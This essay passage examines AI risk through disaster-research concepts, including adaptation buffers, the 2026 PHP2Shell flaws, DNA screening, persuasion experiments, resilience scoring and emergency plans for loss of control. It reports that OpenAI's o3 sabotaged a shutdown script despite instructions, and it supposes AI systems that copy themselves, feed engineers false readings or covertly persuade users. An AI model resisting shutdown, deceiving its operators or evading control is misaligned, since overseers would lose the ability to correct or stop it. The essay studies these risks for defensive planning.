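Something must then set off the harm, such as misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose aims are fine. Their example is early GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of text. The mistake was harmless in a chat window, but an equally strange one might cause harm in a system that controls a power grid.

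Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control. They argue that even perfect alignment would not rule out malfunctions, and that each change in a system's abilities or permissions brings another chance of failure. The argument is sound if the yearly chance of losing control stays roughly constant. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one loss of control within a century is 63 per cent. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year as engineers learn, the total chance never reaches 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability or how it changes. They partly rely on the precautionary principle, which is a reason to prepare for the worst case but not evidence that it will happen.

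They also set a stricter standard for safety than for recovery. Many malfunctions would only stop a system from working, and their category of "bounded" loss of control covers events that people could contain at great cost. A society could survive several of these. Still, their practical advice does not depend on the pessimistic forecast. They would keep advanced systems out of high-stakes settings where possible, give each system only the permissions its task requires, and prepare emergency plans. If a state of vulnerability arrives anyway, they would use monitoring and other safeguards to prevent loss of control for as long as that state lasts.

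### A catastrophe in small steps

In that account, a single failing system causes the disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more gradual route. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligence taking over, causes an existential catastrophe. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

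Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others worse. People who have lost their jobs may be easier to manipulate, and a government nobody trusts will find it harder to respond to an attack on the grid.

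Researchers usually class such problems as social risks and separate them from the risk of extinction. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but can together transform the climate. Liu and colleagues describe a milder version, in which unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda make the public so distrustful that governments pass rushed, counterproductive laws or stop cooperating on other dangers.

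The accumulative route requires damage to arrive faster than societies repair it. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience, each shock removes 10, and the society regains 8 before the next one. It loses 2 units per cycle, and the 46th shock, no larger than the first, uses up what is left. If it regained 10 units each time, it could absorb shocks of that size forever. A small change in the speed of repair therefore determines whether the society collapses, and an observer who watched only the first few shocks might not notice which way it was heading.

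The history of natural disasters gives some reason for optimism, because Asian countries became better at surviving floods and storms even as these continued to strike. But a flood does not usually damage people's ability to agree on what happened, whereas several of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario would weaken the institutions that carry out repairs. The scenario is a thought experiment and does not show that this is happening, but it gives a reason to watch whether societies recover fully from each AI-related shock before the next.

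If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the distinction between hazard and vulnerability depends partly on timing. A hazard this year, such as a wave of automated fraud, leaves people distrustful of their banks and therefore more vulnerable next year. Reducing the hazard now also reduces that later vulnerability, a benefit that is left out of a calculation for a single year.

### Dependence and the ability to stop

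Hendrycks and Mazeika use "enfeeblement" to mean the loss of know-how as people increasingly hand important work to machines. In the extreme case, humanity becomes completely dependent on machines and can no longer govern itself. Long before that, dependence could change how a government responds when it suspects that an AI system is dangerous.

Suppose a model runs a country's power grid, and a failure of control would kill a million people. In the model's first year, engineers can still run the grid by hand, so switching the model off would cause only brief blackouts and about 100 deaths. The government should switch it off if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. By the tenth year, the engineers have retired and switching the model off would cause weeks of blackouts and 10,000 deaths, so the chance would have to be above 1 in 100. A warning of a 1 in 500 chance would justify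 switching the model off in the first year but not in the tenth.

The model is no more dangerous in this example, but the society no longer has an easy way to stop using it, so it rationally tolerates a hundred times as much risk. The society also has less coping capacity, because the retired engineers could have restored the grid after a catastrophe. Under these conditions, a misaligned system would only have to remain useful to avoid being shut down.

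Dependence on AI may extend to defences. If hospitals use AI to detect AI-enabled attacks, a government that switched off every copy of a suspect model could expose them to attackers using other models. If most hospitals and power companies used the same model, switching it off would disrupt all of them at once, which would do far more harm than disrupting any one.

None of this makes dependence on AI uniquely bad. Modern cities depend on electricity, and few people think they should give it up. Dependence is more tolerable when the technology has no aims of its own and when people keep practising an alternative. Airlines, for example, rely heavily on autopilots but still have pilots practise flying by hand in simulators. A power company could keep enough engineers to run the grid without its model and have them do so for a few days each year. This backup costs money every year and brings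 no visible benefit until the model fails, so a company under pressure from competitors is likely to cut it first.

This gives people who put the hazard first a reason to care about vulnerability. A law that lets a government halt a dangerous model is of little use if halting it would close the hospitals. Disaster research counts engineers who can still run the grid by hand as coping capacity, but they also make it possible to remove the hazard.

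## How fast societies can be made less vulnerable to AI-enabled harm

Protections against AI-enabled harm vary widely in how long they take to put in place. A hospital can install a software update in an afternoon, but a power company whose engineers have retired may need years to train new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts these protections by function. *Resistance* comes before a shock and makes it less likely or less severe. *Absorption* keeps essential services going during the shock, *recovery* restores normal service afterwards, and *adaptation* changes society so that later shocks do less harm.

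A hospital can resist ransomware by requiring staff to confirm each login on a second device. It can absorb an attack by dividing its network, so that technicians can shut off the infected part while the rest keeps working. Offline backups let it recover, and reporting the attack to a body that warns other hospitals helps them adapt. A weakness elsewhere can still cancel these gains. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

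All the measures except adaptation have to be ready before a shock. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well most of these work against harm from AI. It is often easier to estimate how long a measure takes to put in place than how much it helps.

### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, which a few companies control, and later in models that anyone can download. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

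Toner offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach indefinitely, and uses a hypothetical about nuclear weapons to explain why. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would go from monitoring enrichment plants to monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but any given AI capability does become cheaper.

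The buffer can begin before a capability exists if someone sees it coming:

**buffer = warning + lag**

The lag is the time from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability, and the warning is how far ahead of that first appearance people recognise the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The time defenders have is the lag plus the warning, so with a nine-month lag and six months of warning they have fifteen months. If testers notice the capability only three months after it appears, the warning is minus three months, and with the same lag defenders have six months. Toner would lengthen the lag by delaying the open release of new capabilities, and the warning by testing how much models help novices with dangerous tasks.

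Suppose a new capability would kill 1,200 people a year in an unprepared society and almost nobody in a prepared one. If the buffer is nine months and the defences take fifteen to build, the society is unprepared for six months and loses 600 people. Delaying the capability's spread by a month and finishing the defences a month sooner would each save 100 lives. But if the defences take only six months, they are ready before the buffer ends, and a longer delay saves nobody.

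Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each defence takes a year, defenders have to work on three defences at once. All three may need the same few software maintainers or public health officials, and each would then take longer than it would alone.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

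### The PHP emergency

Software had a test of this kind in October 2026. About 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 one of its core developers noticed a flaw in how it handles memory. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit the flaw, but nobody found a practical way to do it. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the small security team then considered several repairs. One would have stopped older programs from working, another would have made it easier to knock websites offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The team could not agree, and the work stalled for months.

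Because money was also short, a 2024 outside audit of PHP's code had to concentrate on the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

AI then made the theoretical flaw exploitable. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet, a programme for protecting open-source software that gave researchers at the security company Calif access to restricted OpenAI models. In early August 2026, the researchers found a way to take over computers running PHP, using this flaw and a second one. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while developers changed about 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of code.

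| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August | Calif finds a working attack |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identifying numbers leak, with an exaggerated severity score |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, morning | A software supplier releases files containing the fix too early |
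| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fixes, a day ahead of schedule; mass attempts begin soon afterwards |
| 23 October | Operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, have joined in; no confirmed break-ins |
| 26 October | Attacks have succeeded against decoy servers, but nobody has reported mass break-ins |
| 30 October | Millions of websites and servers still lack the fixes |

The attempt on 17 October is the most worrying entry. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. Better secrecy might have preserved the ten-week head start if they stole the details, but if they found the flaws themselves, it could not have stopped the head start from ending before the fix was ready.

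Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The PHP team therefore wanted everyone to be able to update at the same moment, which the leak made harder. Companies that distribute PHP were still packaging the fix on 20 October, so an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to install it. Even on the 21st, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes.

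Many websites protected themselves by going offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to update immediately or consider going offline, according to *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. A news site can do this for a few hours without much harm, but a hospital that needs its website to receive test results can't.

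Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reports that two days after the fixes came out, nobody had confirmed a break-in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Whittaker credits the careful distribution of the fix to the largest hosting companies, but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The security researcher Sanabria likewise found that the publicly available attack programs did not work. Good preparation, a weak threat or both could explain the absence of mass break-ins, which does not show how well the same response would have worked against an easily exploited flaw.

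The emergency supports Toner's idea in one respect, because restricting access to a strong model gave defenders a head start of up to about ten weeks. But the maintainers had known about one of the flaws for two years, and they fixed it in ten weeks once AI made it urgent. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy as saying that the people who raised the concern in 2024 were right but lacked the skill to prove it without AI. Other projects have probably set aside similar flaws as too hard to exploit.

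### Finding flaws and repairing them

A software fix protects nobody until people install it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that attackers were already using. Organisations took about 55 days to repair half of them after a fix became available, while mass attacks typically began within five days of a flaw's publication. About 8 per cent of the flaws remained after a year. If organisations had kept up the initial pace, only about 1 per cent would have remained, so the last few flaws take much longer to repair than the 55-day figure suggests, and an attacker who looks for the weakest target will find them.

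Some PHP installations will never get an official fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or older versions. PHP also runs inside routers and storage devices, whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considers these devices a low priority as long as outsiders cannot reach them.

Programmes that give defenders early access to strong models have led to the discovery of many software flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview in one version of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 found by an earlier Anthropic model. Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. AI can also write repairs. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the entrants' systems found 54 of 70 planted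 flaws and repaired 43.

These figures mostly count flaws found or repaired at the source, which is a poor measure of how much safer hospitals became. A maintainer has to check each repair, and every user has to install it. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. If discoveries arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, early access may leave defenders with a long list of dangerous, unrepaired flaws that they have to keep secret.

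Researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for the relative advantage of attackers or defenders, and they study which side AI helps more. Both sides can use the same model to find flaws. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to fix all the important ones. But defenders can see the source code, start before the public has the model, and repair a flaw once for millions of users. Bengio and colleagues regard the overall balance as uncertain.

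Replacing fragile code could shift the balance further towards defence. DARPA's TRACTOR project is developing tools to translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. PHP itself is written largely in C, and one of the October flaws was a memory error. A successful translation would remove a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones. But people would have to test the new version against everything that depends on the old one, and the PHP team needed two years to agree on a much smaller change.

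Cryptography takes even longer to replace. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. The companies had used AI to find weaknesses and had reported them to the US government. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

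Earlier replacements of cryptographic algorithms show how long that secrecy might have to last. In 2005 researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm computers use to check whether a file has been altered. Web browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates only in 2017, and the American standards agency NIST plans to retire the algorithm by the end of 2030. NIST began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers in 2016, published the first standards in 2024, and has proposed allowing the old methods until 2035.

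A group of engineers kept the PHP flaws mostly secret for ten weeks. A weakness in a widely used encryption algorithm might have to stay secret for ten years, but other companies' models could rediscover it within months. An attacker could also store encrypted messages now and read them after learning of the weakness, and no later repair would protect those messages. It would therefore make sense to start replacing the algorithm before anyone has shown a practical attack.

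### Engineered pathogens

For biological weapons, the buffer probably began some time ago. Toner judged in early 2025 that it had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving meaningful help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out such help. If open-weight models are at most twelve months behind, the buffer may already have run out. But a model can do well on a biology test without giving its user a laboratory, materials or practical skill.

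Screening DNA orders is the main resistance measure. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check orders and customers, estimates that it represents about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The rest belongs to suppliers that may not screen, and attackers can look for them. Laboratories that make DNA on their own machines also bypass screening unless the machines screen too.

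Rules have spread slowly. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 but did not introduce binding screening requirements until 2024, and those covered only buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the requirements.

Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening programs had missed many harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After the developers updated the programs, most of the new versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work. The study tested only software, and nobody made the proteins. In 2023, researchers at MIT placed orders that should have raised alarm, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. Together, the results suggest that developers can improve screening software within months, but that suppliers often fail to catch dangerous orders in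 practice, which is partly a matter of rules and inspection.

If prevention fails, early detection matters a great deal. When infections double every five days, a health service that notices the outbreak ten days earlier will face a quarter as many infections. Testing sewage and hospital samples for unfamiliar genetic material could provide early warning of pathogens that no doctor is looking for. This testing is most valuable for diseases that spread before people feel ill. Building a testing network takes years, and someone has to decide in advance how officials will respond to an alarm.

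Vaccine development has become faster but is still slow compared with the spread of an epidemic. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine 326 days after the sequence became public. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut this to 100 days. If infections doubled every five days, 100 infections would become about 100 million in that time. If masks and isolation slowed the doubling to every twenty days, the same 100 infections would become 3,200. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would therefore need other measures to slow the spread until it was ready.

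Stockpiles can provide some defenses immediately. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, but officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. The government had handed out about 85 million during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had never fully replaced them. Factories can make masks before anyone knows what the pathogen is, which is an advantage over vaccines. Toner also recommends antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, but these are much harder to develop.

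Defence may be harder in biology than in software. A programmer can test a repair overnight and send it to millions of computers, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials in people because a mistake could hurt the patients it is meant to protect. Website operators can take their sites offline for a day, but a country can't do the same with its population. A model that finds a software flaw often suggests a repair too, while understanding how a virus causes disease does not immediately lead to a cure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

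Biological attackers need materials and practical skill, their work takes longer than a hacker's, and they may infect themselves or be caught. Police and DNA suppliers therefore have more chances to intervene than defenders have against a hacker, but only until someone releases a pathogen that spreads between people.

### Persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people on how vulnerable people are to an AI that tries to change their minds. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

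The result is reassuring about covert influence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The open conversation was about the policy throughout, while the covert chatbot could bring it up only when an opportunity arose. A small effect could still matter at scale. If 40 per cent of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1 per cent of them from one side to the other, the margin in a referendum would change by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close vote.

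The larger effect of open persuasion is harder to classify as harm, because some people may have been persuaded by a good argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A public that no chatbot could persuade would be safer from propaganda but also harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory. Efforts to reduce vulnerability therefore have to help people reject false or manipulative arguments without making them reject good ones.

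Labels do not seem to make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but those told that an AI wrote the message changed their minds about as much as the others. People can learn a message's source from a label, which may be useful for other reasons, but not whether its argument is sound.

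Inoculation, which warns people about manipulative techniques before they meet them, has done slightly better. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) showed short inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. The gain was modest, and a quiz about ordinary online manipulation does not show that viewers would resist a chatbot that can answer their objections one by one.

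Where persuasion could lead to catastrophe, it may be easier to add safeguards to the decision than to make the person deciding harder to persuade. If a chatbot has a 10 per cent chance of persuading an engineer to give it control of a power station, requiring approval from two engineers who judge independently lowers the chance to 1 per cent. The second approval adds much less protection if both engineers consult the same chatbot, because an argument that convinces one may well convince the other. A company could adopt a two-approval rule within weeks, whereas teaching a whole population to recognise manipulation would take years and might not work.

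### Emergency plans for loss of control

A developer that suspects one of its models is out of control can stop running it, which is quick and usually effective while the model exists only on the developer's own computers. But the developer must notice the problem before the model copies itself elsewhere or disables the controls. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The setting was artificial, and o3 was far too weak to escape human control, but the tests show why a shutdown plan should not depend on the model's cooperation.

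Casper and Mindermann list ten principles for managing AI agents, including the ability to interrupt them and limits on what they may do. They also report that models' efforts to undermine control have become a major challenge for safety testing, and that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. An emergency plan that relies on an AI monitor to raise the alarm may fail if the monitor shares the misbehaving model's flaws or if humans cannot check its work.

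Governments have begun to require companies to report AI safety incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report can alert officials, but they still need to know whom to call and what to disconnect.

Power companies have more experience with recovery. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in April 2025, operators restored it within a day. They had plans for restarting power stations without outside electricity, and nothing was interfering with their work. An AI system that controlled parts of the network could interfere by switching stations off again or showing engineers false readings.

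Ukraine's experience in December 2015 is closer to that case. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three companies, then erased data from control computers and flooded a call centre with calls to hinder the response. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and using manual switches, which the hackers could not operate remotely. A more automated grid might have taken longer to restore.

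The case suggests testing an emergency plan by checking whether any step depends on something the AI system can reach. A shutdown command sent over a network fails this test if the system can control the network. Offline backups pass if the system did not corrupt the data before anyone copied it. Hand-operated switches pass if people can still get to them and know how to use them, and if the system has no robots or willing people to stop them.

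If copies of a hostile AI system had spread worldwide, the remaining options would be drastic. In a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Michael Vermeer examined a global internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the hostile system. None offered a dependable solution, and some could do enormous damage. An internet shutdown would also interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so societies would need to be able to live without the internet before they could use a shutdown to regain control.

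### Time needed and time available

Some of these defences take longer to put in place than others, so the same delay in the spread of a capability can help a lot against one danger and hardly at all against another.

| Danger | Time the defence needs | Who has to act | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Weeks for a fix; months or years to install it everywhere | Maintainers, hosting companies and everyone who runs the software | Attackers use new flaws faster than people can install repairs |
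| Weakened cryptography | A decade or more | Standards agencies, software makers and owners of old devices | Attackers can break the encryption before its replacement, or have stored messages to read later |
| Engineered pathogens | Years for rules, detection and stockpiles; 100 to 330 days for a vaccine | Governments, DNA suppliers, drug companies and health services | So many people fall ill that essential services fail |
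| Persuasion | Weeks for approval rules; years for public education, with uncertain benefit | AI companies, schools, and organisations that make critical decisions | The people who check a decision all rely on the same manipulative system |
| Loss of control | Minutes to stop a contained model; months or years to build and rehearse manual fallbacks | Developers, data centres, power companies and governments | The system can reach the means of recovery, or people cannot live without it |

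Suppose governments and companies could add three months to the lag before open-weight models catch up. That is long enough for more than half of organisations to install a patch for an ordinary software flaw, but replacing an encryption standard takes about 40 times as long. For pathogens, three months might be enough to update screening programs but not to build a national detection network. Delaying open release would not reduce the risk of losing control of the developer's own most advanced model, which may be the most dangerous one.

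AI can shorten some parts of this work more than others. If a defence takes twelve months and AI does the two months of design instantly, trials, purchasing and training still take ten. In the PHP emergency, the slow stages were agreeing on a repair and getting people to install it. More maintainers and clearer rules for settling disagreements might have saved more time than a better model would have.

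Defences that take longer to put in place than any plausible lag have to start during the warning period, before anyone has demonstrated the capability. Some of that work will prove unnecessary or protect against the wrong danger. Masks, offline backups and hand-operated switches are safer choices because they remain useful when the forecast is wrong.

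## Whether vulnerability to AI can be measured

A developer can score a new model on a hacking benchmark overnight, but nobody can measure the vulnerability of a country's hospitals that quickly. AI researchers may study the hazard partly because it is easier to measure. UNDRR gave a similar reason for disaster research's focus on hazards.

Some figures on vulnerability exist, such as Verizon's data on how slowly organisations repair software flaws, but the companies' safety frameworks still rely on capability thresholds, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. A bigger reason is probably that capability is easier to test. Analysts can learn about every copy of a model from one test, but they learn little about other hospitals from a drill at one. Developers also have no authority to inspect hospitals. These differences help explain why capability scores are more common, but they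 do not show that the scores predict harm better.

### Scoring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score a society's vulnerability to AI. It starts from the "context gap", a term that other researchers introduced in 2023 because evaluators rarely study the people and institutions around the models they test.

The framework's three categories are vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. The first two mean roughly what they do in disaster research. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce harm over the longer term, partly by making shocks less likely. The table lists some of the suggested indicators.

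| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services; how many businesses suffer attacks | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of extremist groups |
| **Coping capacity** | Number of security professionals; how widely organisations install fixes | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders |
| **Adaptive capacity** | Training of future specialists; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; monitoring for outbreaks |

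Some of these indicators could belong in other categories. Extremist groups are part of the hazard under the definitions used here, and hospital beds could count as coping capacity. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if a society did nothing in response, which would have separated it clearly from coping capacity. They rejected this definition because that harm would be hard to measure.

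They then tried the framework on Australia, using public data. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30 per cent of its businesses with ten or more employees had suffered cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of about 20 per cent. The higher rate could mean that Australian businesses have weak defences, attract more attackers, or notice more of the attacks.

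Other figures seemed to conflict. An international cybersecurity index placed Australia in its top tier, but only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of dangerous biological research, but it scored only 50 per cent and did not require companies to screen DNA orders. A high rank may only show that other countries do worse.

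Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia an overall score because they had no baseline. They had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries. An overall score would also require weights, and nobody knows how many hospital beds should count as much as a DNA screening law. They still identified weaknesses worth correcting, including medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the government's own cybersecurity, so the framework can already serve as a checklist.

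They hope that developers will use such assessments before releasing a model, for example by making it refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low. That would be difficult for a model available worldwide, because an attacker in one country can use it against a hospital in another. They also left out loss of control, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess how well a society could deal with it.

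### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. It assesses how a company's decisions affect everyone else's resilience, rather than how well the company manages its own risks. Four of the 16 indicators concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval. Four concern coping capacity, such as whether users can halt an agent quickly, and eight concern adaptive capacity, such as whether the company publicly reports incidents.

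Simons and colleagues took most of the indicators from risk-management recommendations by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. They then tried the method on Microsoft by searching 21 public documents for keywords linked to each indicator. They read the passages they found and kept the 142 that were relevant.

Microsoft's documents were strongest where resilience also helps sell products, such as security tools and identity controls for agents. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, obligations to shut systems down, and compensation for people harmed by agents. Simons and colleagues also found that many uses Microsoft calls "sensitive" lead to an internal notification rather than a ban.

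The number of relevant passages was a poor guide to these commitments. Risk thresholds had the most passages of any indicator (25), and the correction of errors had 15, yet firm limits and compensation were among the weak areas. A company can write a lot about a danger without promising to act on it. Simons and colleagues could not check whether Microsoft keeps its promises, and Microsoft may have practices that its public documents don't mention. They also have not tested whether a second team of readers would classify the passages the same way.

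### Asking experts

When data are missing, researchers can ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

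The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, then assuming that these would take cost-effective precautions. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven groups of people and organisations were to each risk.

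The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nothing changed. Their highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated that precautions would cut each of these to about 12 per cent but would bring none of the 24 risks below 5 per cent. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and companies that provide computing power and data the least vulnerable. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

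The catastrophe figures are easy to misread because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. Anterola and colleagues estimated losses of about $68 billion a year from public access to one strong hacking model. At that rate, losses would pass $100 billion within two years, possibly without any deaths.

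The risks also overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent.

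They acknowledge that the participants were not proven forecasters, that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The Delphi method can correct misunderstandings, but not a mistake that most of the group shares. Because participants saw one another's answers, their final agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

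The survey has a more basic limit as a measure of vulnerability. Its definition combined exposure with sensitivity to harm, and the experts rated whole sectors worldwide. A rating of 4 for health care does not distinguish a hospital with offline backups from one without them, and it would probably stay the same if half the world's hospitals installed them. The survey also did not cover which precautions would work. Its ratings are useful for deciding which sectors to examine first, but they do not replace that examination.

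### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Pandemic researchers had a detailed measure of preparedness months before COVID-19 began spreading. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries and ranked the United States first. Its six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", meaning wider conditions such as effective government and inequality.

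Countries with high scores did not seem to fare better against COVID-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO) was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion for OECD countries. Several other studies found more deaths in countries with higher scores. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies concluded that the index had failed its first real test.

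The comparison was unfair to well-prepared countries because they tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old. They also test more people and record causes of death more reliably, so fewer of their deaths went uncounted.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. To deal with missing records, they used estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without a pandemic. To deal with age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, and compared the two:

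**mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American rates for each age group**

Suppose two countries have ten million people each. At American rates, the younger country would have 10,000 deaths, but it has 20,000, so its ratio is 2. The older country would have 40,000 but has 30,000, so its ratio is 0.75. The older country has more deaths but did better after accounting for age.

Before the age adjustment, the index had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 with excess deaths per person, which could easily have been chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. It remained negative when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income. But the −0.39 correlation accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. The United States had the highest score and did worse than 40 of the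 other 56 high-income countries.

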